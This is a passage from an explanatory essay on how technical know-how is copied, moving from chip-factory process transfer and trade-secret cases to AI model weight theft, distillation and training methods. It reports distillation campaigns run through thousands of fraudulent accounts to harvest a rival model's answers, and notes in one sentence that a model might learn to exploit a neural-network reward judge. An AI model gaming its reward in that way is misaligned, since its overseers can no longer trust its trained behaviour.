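A chip factory makes many chips at once on a disc of silicon called a wafer. Lithography machines print the patterns, and etching machines remove unwanted material. Making a modern chip takes many hundreds of steps. Engineers find the right temperature, pressure, gas flow and timing for each step by trial and error on their factory's machines, and they keep adjusting as the machines age.

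A chip factory's process know-how consists of its machine settings and the judgment needed to keep them working. The settings are explicit knowledge because the machines store them as files. The tacit part includes knowing which of thousands of measurements to worry about, and which machine to suspect, when the yield falls.

Small differences matter because every chip has to survive every step. If there are n steps, and each succeeds with probability p whatever happened at the others, then

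yield = p^n

If a factory makes chips in 1,000 steps that each succeed 99.9 per cent of the time, about 37 per cent of its chips work. In a factory where each step succeeds 99.99 per cent of the time, about 90 per cent work. Processing a wafer costs roughly the same in both, so the first factory pays almost two and a half times as much for each working chip, although the difference at any single step is hardly noticeable. This calculation is a simplification, since one wrong setting can ruin a whole wafer and memory makers build in spare cells to replace faulty ones.

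Chip makers needed decades of practice to reach high yields. According to Intel's *21st Century Semiconductor Manufacturing* (1998), only 40 per cent of wafers got through the production line in 1975, and 40 per cent of the chips on those wafers worked, so about one chip in six was good. By 1997 the figures were 90 and 85 per cent, or about three chips in four, although the chips were ten times as complex.

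### Copying a whole factory

Intel learned how much these details matter by moving processes between its own factories. At first, each new factory chose newer machines or its own settings. For one generation of chips, a reliability problem delayed a new factory by three months, and the factory took about a year to match the original line's yield. Engineers found that air pressure and rinse water temperature affected the chips. The length of a hose that cooled an electrode once had a catastrophic effect, much as the length of a wire determined whether a TEA laser worked.

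Intel responded with a rule called "Copy Exactly!" Engineers who set up a new factory must copy everything that might affect the process, including the diameter of the pipes and the number of bends in them. They compare the new line with the original at every stage, from the gas entering each machine to the finished chip. If a measurement differs, they must find the cause. They may not compensate by adjusting another setting, because that could affect something nobody is measuring. According to China Daily (2006), Intel copied even the colour of the workers' gloves and the type of fluorescent lights.

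Engineers disliked the rule, since companies normally train and reward them for making improvements. In a talk published by the Stanford entrepreneurship programme STVP (2024), an Intel executive recalled that when the 21 people at a meeting asked to vote on the rule, he agreed and gave himself 22 votes.

Intel reported that later factories matched the original line's yield from their first wafers. When a fault appeared in the metal wiring of one generation, engineers took only a week to trace it to a typing error in a recipe, because so little else differed between the factories.

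Intel's "Copy Exactly!" rule lets a firm reproduce a process without knowing which details matter, but only if the firm has the original factory to copy. Someone with only a stolen recipe would not know details such as how many bends the pipes have. Even with the original factory to copy, Intel sent employees to its development laboratory in Oregon for more than a year, each to learn a small part of the recipe. The evidence that the rule works comes from Intel itself, and its engineers warned against using it to develop a new process, which requires experimentation.

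The Arizona factory of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips for other firms, gives a rough idea of how long such a transfer takes. TSMC announced the factory in May 2020 and planned to start production in 2024. In 2023 it postponed the start to 2025 because it could not find enough workers skilled at installing the machines, and it sent technicians from Taiwan. Large-scale production began at the end of 2024, about four and a half years after the announcement. The factory used a process TSMC had been running in Taiwan since 2022, and its early yields were reportedly as good as those in Taiwan.

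Construction and permits probably took most of that time. Taiwan's government also wants TSMC's newest process to stay on the island, which explains some of the gap between the two countries. Still, TSMC took four and a half years even with all the documents, its own engineers and its usual suppliers. By comparison, a rival that needs six or seven years to copy a process seems less slow.

### Liang Mong-song

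Liang Mong-song worked at TSMC for nearly 20 years. He was one of the key people in its development of the FinFET, a transistor in which current runs through a thin upright fin of silicon and the gate controls it from three sides. According to AppleInsider, he left in 2009 after TSMC passed him over for promotion to head of research. He later became chief technology officer of the Samsung division that made processors.

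TSMC sued Liang Mong-song, a former employee who had gone to work for Samsung. In August 2015 Taiwan's Supreme Court ruled that he had given Samsung trade secrets. *TSMC Wins Lawsuit Against Ex-Employee Now at Samsung* (Patterson, 2015) reports that these included TSMC's 28-nanometre process. Nanometre figures are now mostly labels for generations of chip technology, with smaller numbers for newer ones. Outside experts had compared the two companies' chips and found that Samsung's grew more like TSMC's over three generations. They found seven important parts of the process nearly identical. The silicon-germanium inside one type of Samsung transistor had the same diamond shape as TSMC's, while IBM, which had shared technology with Samsung, used a U shape.

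The court barred Liang from working for Samsung until the end of 2015. According to TIPLO's *TSMC Wins Case Against Former Exec for Leaking Trade Secrets to Samsung* (2015), the court also forbade him to reveal information about TSMC's research staff, so that Samsung could not use it to recruit them. One person cannot transfer a process with hundreds of steps on his own, but he may know exactly which people to hire.

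Samsung then moved ahead of TSMC. In January 2015 TSMC's chairman, Morris Chang, admitted that his company would lose to Samsung in FinFET chips that year. CDRinfo reports that Taiwan's *CommonWealth* magazine credited Liang with a key role in Samsung's advance. But Samsung was already one of the world's largest chip makers, with its own researchers and a great deal of money, so it might have caught up without him. TSMC was ahead again within a few years.

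Liang's next move is a better comparison because his new employer was much weaker. In 2017 he joined SMIC, China's largest contract chip maker. The trade journalists Lien and Shen expected him to take the company into FinFET production (*Will Mong-song Liang face another trade secrets lawsuit?*). SMIC began making FinFET chips in 2019 and was shipping 7-nanometre chips by 2022.

SMIC reportedly had TSMC's documents long before. In 2006 TSMC sued it for "massive corporate espionage". According to LexisNexis' *TSMC v. SMIC*, the complaint accused SMIC of copying stolen information down to the typing errors. The case went to trial in 2009 and ended in a settlement. Eight years later SMIC was still trying to enter FinFET production, which both TSMC and Samsung had reached by 2015. This suggests that an experienced leader helped SMIC more than the documents had. The evidence is weak because SMIC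 had also hired former TSMC staff in the early period, and it had much more government money in the later one.

### Samsung's memory recipe and CXMT

The South Korean cases concern DRAM, the memory that holds data while a computer is working. In 2016 Samsung was the only company mass-producing the newest generation, which started at 18 nanometres. Samsung had spent about five years and 1.6 trillion won developing it, according to TechSpot. China's ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) was then a new company with no product.

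Korea JoongAng Daily's *Ex-Samsung employee's chip leak sentence cut on appeal* reports that a Samsung engineer named Park copied the specifications of the 18-nanometre process by hand onto 12 pages in September 2016 and smuggled them out. He is now the subject of an Interpol notice. His notes came from a Process Recipe Plan of about 600 steps. *Кража века в мире чипов* (2026), a Russian trade report on the case, says that such a plan can give the order of the steps, the temperatures and pressures, and the equipment each step needs. It does not give the design of the memory cells or the patterns the factory prints, although someone copying the process could learn some of this by taking finished chips apart. South Korean prosecutors say that CXMT reverse-engineered Samsung's chips.

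CXMT hired former Samsung staff as well as obtaining the recipe. Kim, a former Samsung employee, headed the first phase of its development, and Yang, a former Samsung executive, headed the second. Kim received a sentence of six years and four months in April 2026. Yang is on trial, as are former team leaders responsible for eight key parts of the process. Jeon, who had worked at Samsung for 28 years, managed equipment purchases for CXMT, which paid him about 2.9 billion won over six years. An appeal court cut his sentence from seven years to five in the autumn of 2026, partly because he had testified in another case. He said CXMT's chief executive had threatened to report the Korean staff to their own government unless they brought him Samsung's recipes. Jeon had good reason to blame his superiors, so his account needs support from other witnesses.

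CXMT began mass production in 2019 with a 22-nanometre process and reached 18 nanometres in 2023, seven years after Park copied the recipe. An experienced manufacturer usually needs three to five years to develop a new DRAM process and get an acceptable yield, so the recipe did not let CXMT match Samsung's original pace. But CXMT also had to build a company, whereas Samsung already had factories and trained staff. CXMT also had rights to technology from Qimonda, a German memory maker that went bankrupt in 2009, and nobody has shown publicly which of CXMT's products depended on Samsung's data.

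The gap has since narrowed. Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took apart new Huawei phones for *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* and found Samsung memory in some and CXMT memory in others. The CXMT chips, packaged in late 2025, were roughly one generation behind the Samsung chips, which used a process Samsung had been shipping in volume since 2022. Reuters reported that prosecutors also believe the leak helped China develop high-bandwidth memory, the stacked DRAM that AI processors use.

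The recipe was explicit knowledge, so CXMT's progress cannot be credited to tacit skill alone. According to prosecutors, the company took the document, the finished chips and the people who knew how to use them. The Straits Times reported in *Ex-Samsung engineer handed 6-year jail sentence in South Korea over China leak* that, in a separate case in 2023, prosecutors accused another former Samsung executive of stealing blueprints to reproduce an entire chip factory in China, which he denied. If the accusation is true, he was attempting Copy Exactly without authorisation.

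### TSMC's 2-nanometre process

Taiwan's best-known recent case involved an equipment supplier rather than a rival chip maker. In August 2025 prosecutors charged Chen Li-ming, a former TSMC engineer who had worked on yields and then joined the marketing division of the Taiwanese branch of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that sells equipment to TSMC. According to Taipei Times' *Offenders sentenced up to 10 years for spying on TSMC* (2026), he repeatedly asked engineers who were still at TSMC for confidential information between 2023 and 2025. They gave him material about the etching machines used in the 2-nanometre process. He wanted it to help Tokyo Electron improve its own machines and win more orders.

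In April 2026 a court sentenced Chen to ten years in prison and three TSMC employees to between two and six years, and it fined the Tokyo Electron branch NT$150 million. Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court rejected the appeals of two former TSMC employees in July. TSMC had begun mass production of 2-nanometre chips at the end of 2025, according to ABC Color's *Taiwán impone penas de hasta 10 años de cárcel* (2026). Tokyo Electron said it had found no evidence that the information reached anyone else, so there is no known rival whose progress could show how useful the information was.

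The case shows that equipment suppliers, as well as the chip maker, hold some of the know-how behind a process. An etching machine arrives with settings that its manufacturer worked out with earlier customers, so a firm that buys the same machine also buys some of that know-how. If export controls cut a firm off from those suppliers, it loses both the machines and the know-how.

James (2026) reports in *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China* that prosecutors charged a former TSMC deputy manager in July 2026 with copying 21 confidential documents. The prosecutors said the case grew out of an investigation into a spy network linked to the Chinese military. It is too early to know whether anyone in China used the documents.

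### SMIC without the newest machines

China's largest known shortage is of lithography machines. Older machines print with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. The newest use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose much shorter wavelength can print finer patterns in one pass. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines, and it has never sold one to a customer in China, because the Dutch government, under American pressure, has blocked exports since 2018.

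SMIC works around this by printing in several stages. Ahmad and Wagner worked out how it made the narrow fins in the Kirin 9030, a phone processor designed by Huawei. SMIC prints lines 128 nanometres apart, coats their sides with a thin film and removes the original lines, which leaves two thin lines for every original one. Repeating this gives four lines for every original one, 32 nanometres apart. The method is well known, but every extra stage adds cost and another chance of misaligning one pattern with the last.

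SMIC's newest process, N+3, achieves an impressive transistor density. It fits 113.4 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 107.7 million for TSMC's N6, which uses some EUV. However, N6 is several generations old, and the Kirin 9030 performs about as well as the best Android phones of three years earlier. Apple's low-power core ran 20 per cent faster than Huawei's main core on whole-number calculations and used 1 watt instead of 4.5. Some of that difference comes from Apple's design, so the comparison overstates SMIC's weakness as a manufacturer.

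SMIC does not publish its yields. 3DTested reported that an analyst at TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart, expected N+3 to face "significant yield challenges". The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that about 40 per cent of the newest AI processors SMIC makes for Huawei were usable, up from about 20 per cent a year earlier.

A yield for one chip says little about another of a different size. If random defects are spread evenly over a wafer, then

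yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of the chip. The Kirin 9030 covers about 140 square millimetres, and the small MediaTek phone chip that Ahmad and Wagner used to represent N6 covers about 29. A factory that got 90 per cent of the smaller chips right would get only about 60 per cent of the larger ones right. AI processors are several times larger again, so a 40 per cent yield on those could go with a much better yield on phone chips.

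At the government's direction, SMIC is also licensing N+3 and the process before it to another Chinese manufacturer, Hua Hong. Li (2026) reports in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* that China has begun producing its own immersion machines, the most advanced type of DUV machine, for limited commercial use. SMIC has so far depended mostly on equipment it bought before 2022.

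### A prototype built by former ASML engineers

China is also trying to make an EUV machine. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes a prototype that a team in Shenzhen completed early that year. Two people with knowledge of the project, the report's main sources, said that the machine produced EUV light but had not made a working chip.

An EUV machine fires lasers at molten tin 50,000 times a second, turning the tin into plasma hot enough to emit extreme ultraviolet light. Mirrors that take months to make then focus the light. The project bought second-hand parts from old ASML machines and assigned about 100 recent graduates to take components apart and reassemble them. A camera filmed each desk, and graduates who succeeded received a bonus.

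The same sources said that reverse engineering the machines would have been nearly impossible without the former ASML engineers. The project recruited recently retired Chinese-born engineers, some of whom worked under false names. Lin Nan, formerly ASML's head of light source technology, now leads a group in Shanghai that filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. The prototype is still much larger than ASML's machine. Its optics are also poorer, because its builders have struggled to get mirrors like those that the German company Carl Zeiss makes for ASML. The former ASML engineers could not supply Zeiss's skill in making these mirrors, and the project does not seem to have hired Zeiss staff.

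ASML built its first prototype in 2001, and its customers first sold chips made with the technology in 2019. The Chinese government wants working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Either date would mean a much shorter wait than ASML's 18 years, as one might expect when the copier has former insiders and an example to follow. But the project has not yet produced working chips, and ASML's history shows that progress can be slowest in the years after a first prototype.

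News from the autumn of 2026 suggests that China has made progress on parts of the EUV machine. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reports a 15-watt source with 90 per cent Chinese components that is still years from commercial use. ASML's production machines need about 250 watts or more, because a weak source takes too long to print each wafer. In October the Korean journalist Jo (2026) judged in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* that China was still far behind.

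### Skill, equipment and scale

TSMC began mass-producing 7-nanometre chips in 2018 without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, using broadly the same kind of lithography machine that SMIC used for its own 7-nanometre chips four years later. EUV therefore cannot explain this gap of about four years. Missing skill probably explains much of it, but SMIC also had less money and had faced American restrictions on other equipment since 2020.

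The gap then grew. TSMC began mass production at 5 nanometres in 2020, using EUV. According to TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed*, SMIC's newest process is still significantly less dense than the 5-nanometre processes of TSMC and Samsung, so SMIC is at least six years behind on this measure. Ahmad and Wagner think its next process could match TSMC's 5-nanometre density without EUV, but at higher cost and with less margin for error. The difference between four years and six or more is a rough estimate of how far the lack of EUV machines has set SMIC back. The estimate is probably too low, because density doesn't reflect cost, yield or power use.

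Samsung and Intel can also buy EUV machines, yet both have trailed TSMC, so the machines alone do not produce a lead. According to Xataka's *SMIC ya tiene lista la tecnología de fabricación de chips más avanzada*, Samsung has only 7.2 per cent of the market for making other companies' chips, and SMIC has just over 5 per cent. Samsung and Intel must lack some combination of skill and practice on customers' chips.

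Scale is hard to separate from skill, because a factory that processes more wafers finds more faults and earns more money to fix them. SMIC's revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* (Ma, 2026, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). TSMC's revenue was about ten times as much in the third quarter of 2025.

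Export controls have probably narrowed this difference in one respect. Huawei was one of TSMC's largest customers until American rules ended the relationship in 2020, and SMIC now makes its processors. Chinese customers supplied 90.8 per cent of SMIC's revenue in the third quarter. The controls deny SMIC the best machines but give it a large, demanding customer and steady practice on difficult chips, which the Soviet chip industry never had.

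## Copying a finished AI model: stolen weights and distillation

A finished AI model is a file, so its developer can move it without the difficulty a chip maker faces when it moves a process to a new factory and has to reach a good yield all over again. The file contains an enormous set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model gives good answers. The weights hold nearly everything the model has learned. A copy of the file is identical to the original, and software can confirm that every digit has arrived. The Glasgow physicists, by contrast, worked on sapphire for months without knowing what they were missing.

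### What the file gives a copier

Helen Toner, who heads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on the board of the AI company OpenAI, described the risk in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (April 2026). She estimated that the weights of a leading model take up several terabytes. A thief would get the model's abilities without the expert team, the months of research or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training it, and could also modify the model or build on it.

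Some developers let anyone download their models' weights. One such open-weight model, Kimi K3 from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. At one byte per weight, the file is 2.8 terabytes and would take a little over six hours to download at one gigabit a second, far less time than Tupolev's thousand draftsmen needed to draw the parts of a B-29.

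Running the model is harder than copying it. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it would take 35 of them just to hold a 2.8-terabyte model. Serving many customers at once takes many more. Moonshot itself stopped accepting new users a few days after it released Kimi K3, because it lacked the computing power.

The copier also needs software that combines the weights in the right order and shares the work among the chips. Good public software exists for open-weight models, and companies that rent out computing power run such models routinely. A closed model may have an unusual design that this software does not support, so a thief would need competent engineers. This requires fairly modest absorptive capacity compared with what CXMT needed to use Samsung's memory recipe.

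A stolen model also becomes outdated. When its developer replaces it, the thief must steal the replacement or learn to train its own models. Similarly, the laboratory that bought a TEA laser after failing to build one could use it but not make another.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, argues that stolen weights give a thief a capability that can be used immediately, without any research. Stolen algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how behind AI models, let a thief build further models, but only with enough chips, data and engineers. However, weights can also reveal some of the techniques that produced them, much as a dismantled chip reveals its circuit.

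### Guarding the file

Weights are easier to guard than researchers' insights because a company can keep the file on a few secure servers. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, was the first systematic framework for protecting weights. It identifies 38 distinct ways an attacker might get at the weights and defines five levels of security, according to a summary by Irregular, a security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report. It covers attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to states with very large resources. A 2026 draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, sets out requirements for the highest level, which could plausibly stop a top-priority operation by the most capable states.

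The best-known leaks were much less dramatic. In February 2023 Meta, the owner of Facebook, shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them on a public forum. Early in 2024 the head of Mistral, a French developer, confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked an older model. In both cases the developer had already given the weights to outsiders.

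There is no well-documented public case of a rival stealing the weights of a leading closed model. The known thefts Toner cites were of OpenAI's internal discussions of its methods, Google's chip designs, and training data from the supplier Mercor. The lack of a public case is weak evidence that no rival has stolen weights, because the owner of a stolen file still has the original and may not notice the theft, and a government that had copied a model would have good reason to use it quietly.

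### How distillation works

A rival can copy some of a model's abilities without its weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers often do this with their own models to make smaller versions that are cheaper to run. Google's Gemini Flash models, for example, are distilled from larger Gemini models.

Google researchers developed the original method in 2015 for models that recognise images and speech. Suppose a teacher model looks at a photograph and gives a probability of 0.90 that it shows a cat, 0.09 that it shows a lynx and 0.01 that it shows a lorry. A person labelling the photograph would write only "cat". The teacher's probabilities also tell the student that cats look much more like lynxes than like lorries. If p is the teacher's probability for each possible answer and q is the student's, training adjusts the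 student's weights to reduce

loss = −Σ p log q

The sum covers all the possible answers, and the loss is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

An outsider who uses a commercial language model normally sees only the text it writes, not the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word. The student model is therefore trained to predict the words the teacher wrote. This text is a cruder signal, but a developer can collect a great deal of it. The developer can also use the teacher to write exercises or to grade the student's attempts at them.

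*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for examples of distillation. In one example from 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, used translation to turn them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, and further trained a model from the Chinese company Alibaba on the result. A former Alibaba engineer said the appeal was being able to use the result of one expensive query repeatedly.

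Distillation transfers only some of the teacher's abilities, depending largely on what the developer asks the teacher to do. The American company Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argues that a rival's copy is unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop the original from helping with weapons or cyberattacks. Toner told the senators that a developer cannot steal a whole model through distillation. Distillation can shorten or replace some stages of training, but the developer still has to do the rest, and the teacher's answers do not include its weights or training methods.

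### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and its terms forbid customers from using Claude's answers to train competing models without permission.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main abilities it sought |
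|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, and grading answers for use in training |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Reasoning, coding, and using tools and computers |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and using tools |

Anthropic says MiniMax was still collecting answers when it discovered the campaign. After Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic also found that DeepSeek had asked Claude to answer politically sensitive questions in ways that would pass Chinese censorship, probably to train its own models to avoid those subjects.

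Anthropic identified the companies from technical records of the traffic, which it did not publish. It said that in some cases other firms had seen the same activity on their own systems. Anthropic competes with the three companies and supports export controls on chips, so it benefits if people accept this explanation of their progress. Defense One (2026) reports that OpenAI told members of Congress in the same month that it had seen signs of "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models."

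The White House made the accusation official on 23 April, when Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote to federal agencies that foreign entities based mainly in China were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distill U.S. frontier AI systems" (quoted in Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*). He did not name any company. He promised that the government would share information with American developers and explore ways to hold the foreign entities accountable.

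In July, a few days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Kratsios accused the company of distilling Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's best models. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that Kimi K3 called itself Claude in a significant share of its answers. This suggests that Claude's writing was in its training data, but it is weak evidence of a deliberate distillation campaign, because a lot of Claude's writing is on the public internet.

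Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that Kimi K3's gains came from changes to the model's architecture, not from distillation. One of its employees, Randy Xian, joked that the company must have trained a new model in 15 days, since Fable 5 had become public on 1 July and Kimi K3 on 15 July. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes him and reports that several AI experts called the accusations political or reckless and pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's answers.

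Xian makes a good argument that Moonshot did not build all of Kimi K3 from Fable 5's answers, but it does not rule out a smaller contribution. Developers train a model in two main stages, a long pretraining stage that builds its basic abilities and a shorter post-training stage that improves it at particular tasks. If MiniMax could change its target within a day, two weeks would be enough to collect useful answers for post-training. Moonshot could also have used answers from earlier versions of Claude.

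China's Ministry of Commerce responded on 27 July in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). It rejected the claims as unsupported by evidence and repeated the argument about the short interval. It also accused the United States of a double standard, saying it understood that many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

### How much the copying contributed

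The published counts show that somebody collected many of Claude's answers, but not how much this improved the resulting models. If the average exchange contained 1,000 words, which is only a guess, 16 million exchanges would come to 16 billion words. Toner says leading models are trained on many trillions of words. The exchanges would therefore be less than 1 per cent of even a two-trillion-word collection, and could not replace pretraining. Post-training uses much less data, however. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges, the smallest of the three totals, are about fourteen times the number of examples in the Shanghai project.

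Toner thinks distillation helps Chinese developers at least somewhat, but is unlikely to be the main reason they can follow American companies so closely. Another reason she gives is innovation by Chinese scientists. Just Security's author favours sanctions on the companies, yet accepts that the public record does not show how central distillation is to any of them. This concession carries some weight, since a stronger claim would have helped the case for sanctions. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers disputed this, calling distillation one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

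Some of the American accusations involve other causes too. Kratsios claimed that Moonshot had bought servers with restricted Nvidia chips and used more of these chips in Thailand, probably to train its models. If he is right, some of Kimi K3's ability came from computing power that export controls were meant to keep from Moonshot.

The best evidence of how much distillation contributes may come from attempts to stop it. By September 2026 Anthropic had linked nearly 200 million exchanges to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI. That was twelve times the February figure, although better detection may explain some of the increase. American companies strengthened their safeguards. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report carried by The Business Times in late November, quotes people familiar with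 the companies who said these safeguards had slowed both Z.AI and Moonshot.

Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November. One of these people said it was late partly because of the safeguards, and that the company had then hoped to release it by the end of the year, a total delay of a month or two. The same person expected new American limits on renting chips in overseas data centres to push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expected that losing all its overseas computing power would increase the time between its major models from six months to a year or more.

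On this account, distillation saves Chinese developers some time, but computing power matters more to them. The account comes from unnamed sources, and developers may prefer to blame American restrictions for their own problems. Another source told Reuters that Moonshot had started distilling models from Google and Meta as Anthropic's and OpenAI's became harder to use, so the results of the safeguards may show only part of distillation's effect. In the same week as the report, Z.AI released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, which it claimed matched models three or four times its size.

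### What the open-weight gap can show

The gap between open-weight and closed models helps show how long a stolen model would be worth having. Researchers usually measure it as the time between a closed model first reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model matching it. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, estimated a gap of four to seven months on cyber tasks.

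Once an open-weight model is as good as the stolen one, the thief has nothing that its rivals cannot download for free. If the gap is g months, the thief steals a model a months after its release and needs s months to get it running, then

months of advantage = g − a − s

If open-weight models match a model four months after its release, a thief who steals it one month after release and needs another month to set it up has an advantage over them of about two months. If they take seven months, the advantage is about five. Stealing the model two months before release would add three months in either case.

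The result is only a rough limit. Open-weight models may match a closed one on average and still lack the particular skill that the thief wanted. The benchmarks, or standard tests, used to measure these gaps may also make open-weight models look closer than they are. According to ASIS International, a security professionals' association, Kratsios similarly warned that distilled models could appear comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. A thief looking for weaknesses in a rival's system could keep learning from the copy for as long as the rival used the original. The limit also holds only while somebody keeps releasing good open-weight models.

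The four-month gap does not show how the open-weight developers caught up. They may distil each new closed model, do equally good research with fewer chips, or have hired people who know the leaders' methods. They also learn from one another. Just Security cites an analysis which found that other Chinese laboratories were using open-weight releases and published techniques to adopt abilities extracted from American models. A developer could therefore benefit from distillation without ever querying Claude.

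Changes in the gap would be more informative than its size. If distillation had been the main reason the gap was small, effective safeguards should widen it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects it to widen in the near term, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). But he thinks the safeguards mainly affect the post-training of intermediate releases, while the limits on overseas computing affect the large pretraining runs behind flagship models. The limits took effect on 19 November, within months of the stronger safeguards, so either could cause a wider gap in 2027.

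Differences between companies might help to separate the two causes. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas data centres than other Chinese developers do. Z.AI and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to train on its chips. If developers with enough computing power at home fell behind as quickly as Moonshot, this would suggest that the loss of distillation was holding them back, though another cause could be that Huawei's chips are unreliable in long training runs.

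## The know-how of training AI models

A rival that steals or distils a finished model must still learn to build the next one if it wants to keep up. Whether it can copy that ability depends on how much of the leader's method somebody could write down or explain. The leading developers keep most of their methods secret, so the evidence comes from the few methods they have published, attempts to reproduce the results of research papers, lawsuits and staff moves.

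### What makes an idea easy to take

For Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, algorithmic insights include methods for training the base model, for post-training and for running the finished model cheaply, but not machine-learning knowledge that is already public. Four properties affect how easily an insight leaks:

- Size: a thief can memorise a few lines of pseudocode, but a complete training system may have tens of thousands of lines of code.
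- Access: an insight that every engineer needs is more exposed than one that only a small team uses.
- Medium: an insight may exist in code, in documents or only in people's heads, and each requires a different kind of theft.
- Observability: outsiders can infer some insights from the product, while a subtle training trick may leave no visible sign.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between an insight's value and how hard it is to steal. Their example is the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. Experts at a RAND workshop thought an idea this compact could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

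Most of the twenty experts worked in security, and RAND lists only one under AI research, so they were better placed to judge how a secret gets out than what a rival could do with it. The themes RAND identified in the discussion include the possibility of sharing an insight in a 30-minute call and the importance of knowing what does not work. A team learns what does not work through many failed experiments, so this knowledge probably takes much longer to pass on.

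### The case that leads are fragile

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that AI companies could easily lose their lead. He thought better methods mattered about as much to progress as more computing power. The leading American companies had stopped publishing their methods, and he thought they would be years ahead of China if they could keep them secret. But thousands of people had access to the most important secrets and could pass on many of them in a short conversation. He predicted that American companies would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months.

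Aschenbrenner estimated that stolen methods would be worth as much to China as a computer cluster ten or more times larger. RAND cites research on language models which found that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. After t months of progress at that rate, better methods reduce the computing power needed by a factor of

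2^(t/8)

A tenfold saving therefore takes about 27 months, so Aschenbrenner's estimate implies that, without theft, China would have been more than two years behind in methods.

Aschenbrenner's 24 months ended in June 2026, and no gap of that size had appeared. In May, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models, the best of which are mostly Chinese, were about four months behind closed ones. Leaks could explain this, but so could distillation or independent discovery. He had especially wanted to protect new ways of training models by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, but a Chinese company published one seven months after his essay.

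Aschenbrenner also thought that companies could defend their secrets, because probably only dozens of people at each company need to know the key implementation details of a breakthrough. A rival that needs those details too will not be able to copy the breakthrough just by overhearing the basic idea.

### How quickly others repeated DeepSeek's method

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, but did not publish its training method. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well on mathematics and coding tests, and described R1's training method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

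DeepSeek started from its existing base model, V3, and trained it by reinforcement learning alone. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains that the model earned rewards for correct answers and for putting its reasoning in the required format. The training rule, called GRPO, compares several answers to the same question. If their rewards have mean m and standard deviation s, an answer with reward r gets the score

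(r − m) / s

Training then makes answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If the model gives eight answers, two of them correct, and earns 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one, the correct answers score about 1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6.

DeepSeek used fixed rules to give the rewards because it found that a model might learn to exploit a neural network judge, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which retraces the project. The trained model, R1-Zero, reasoned well, but its answers mixed languages and were hard to read. DeepSeek therefore made R1 by adding a small set of human-designed examples and alternating between training on examples and reinforcement learning. This made the answers easier to read and improved the model's performance.

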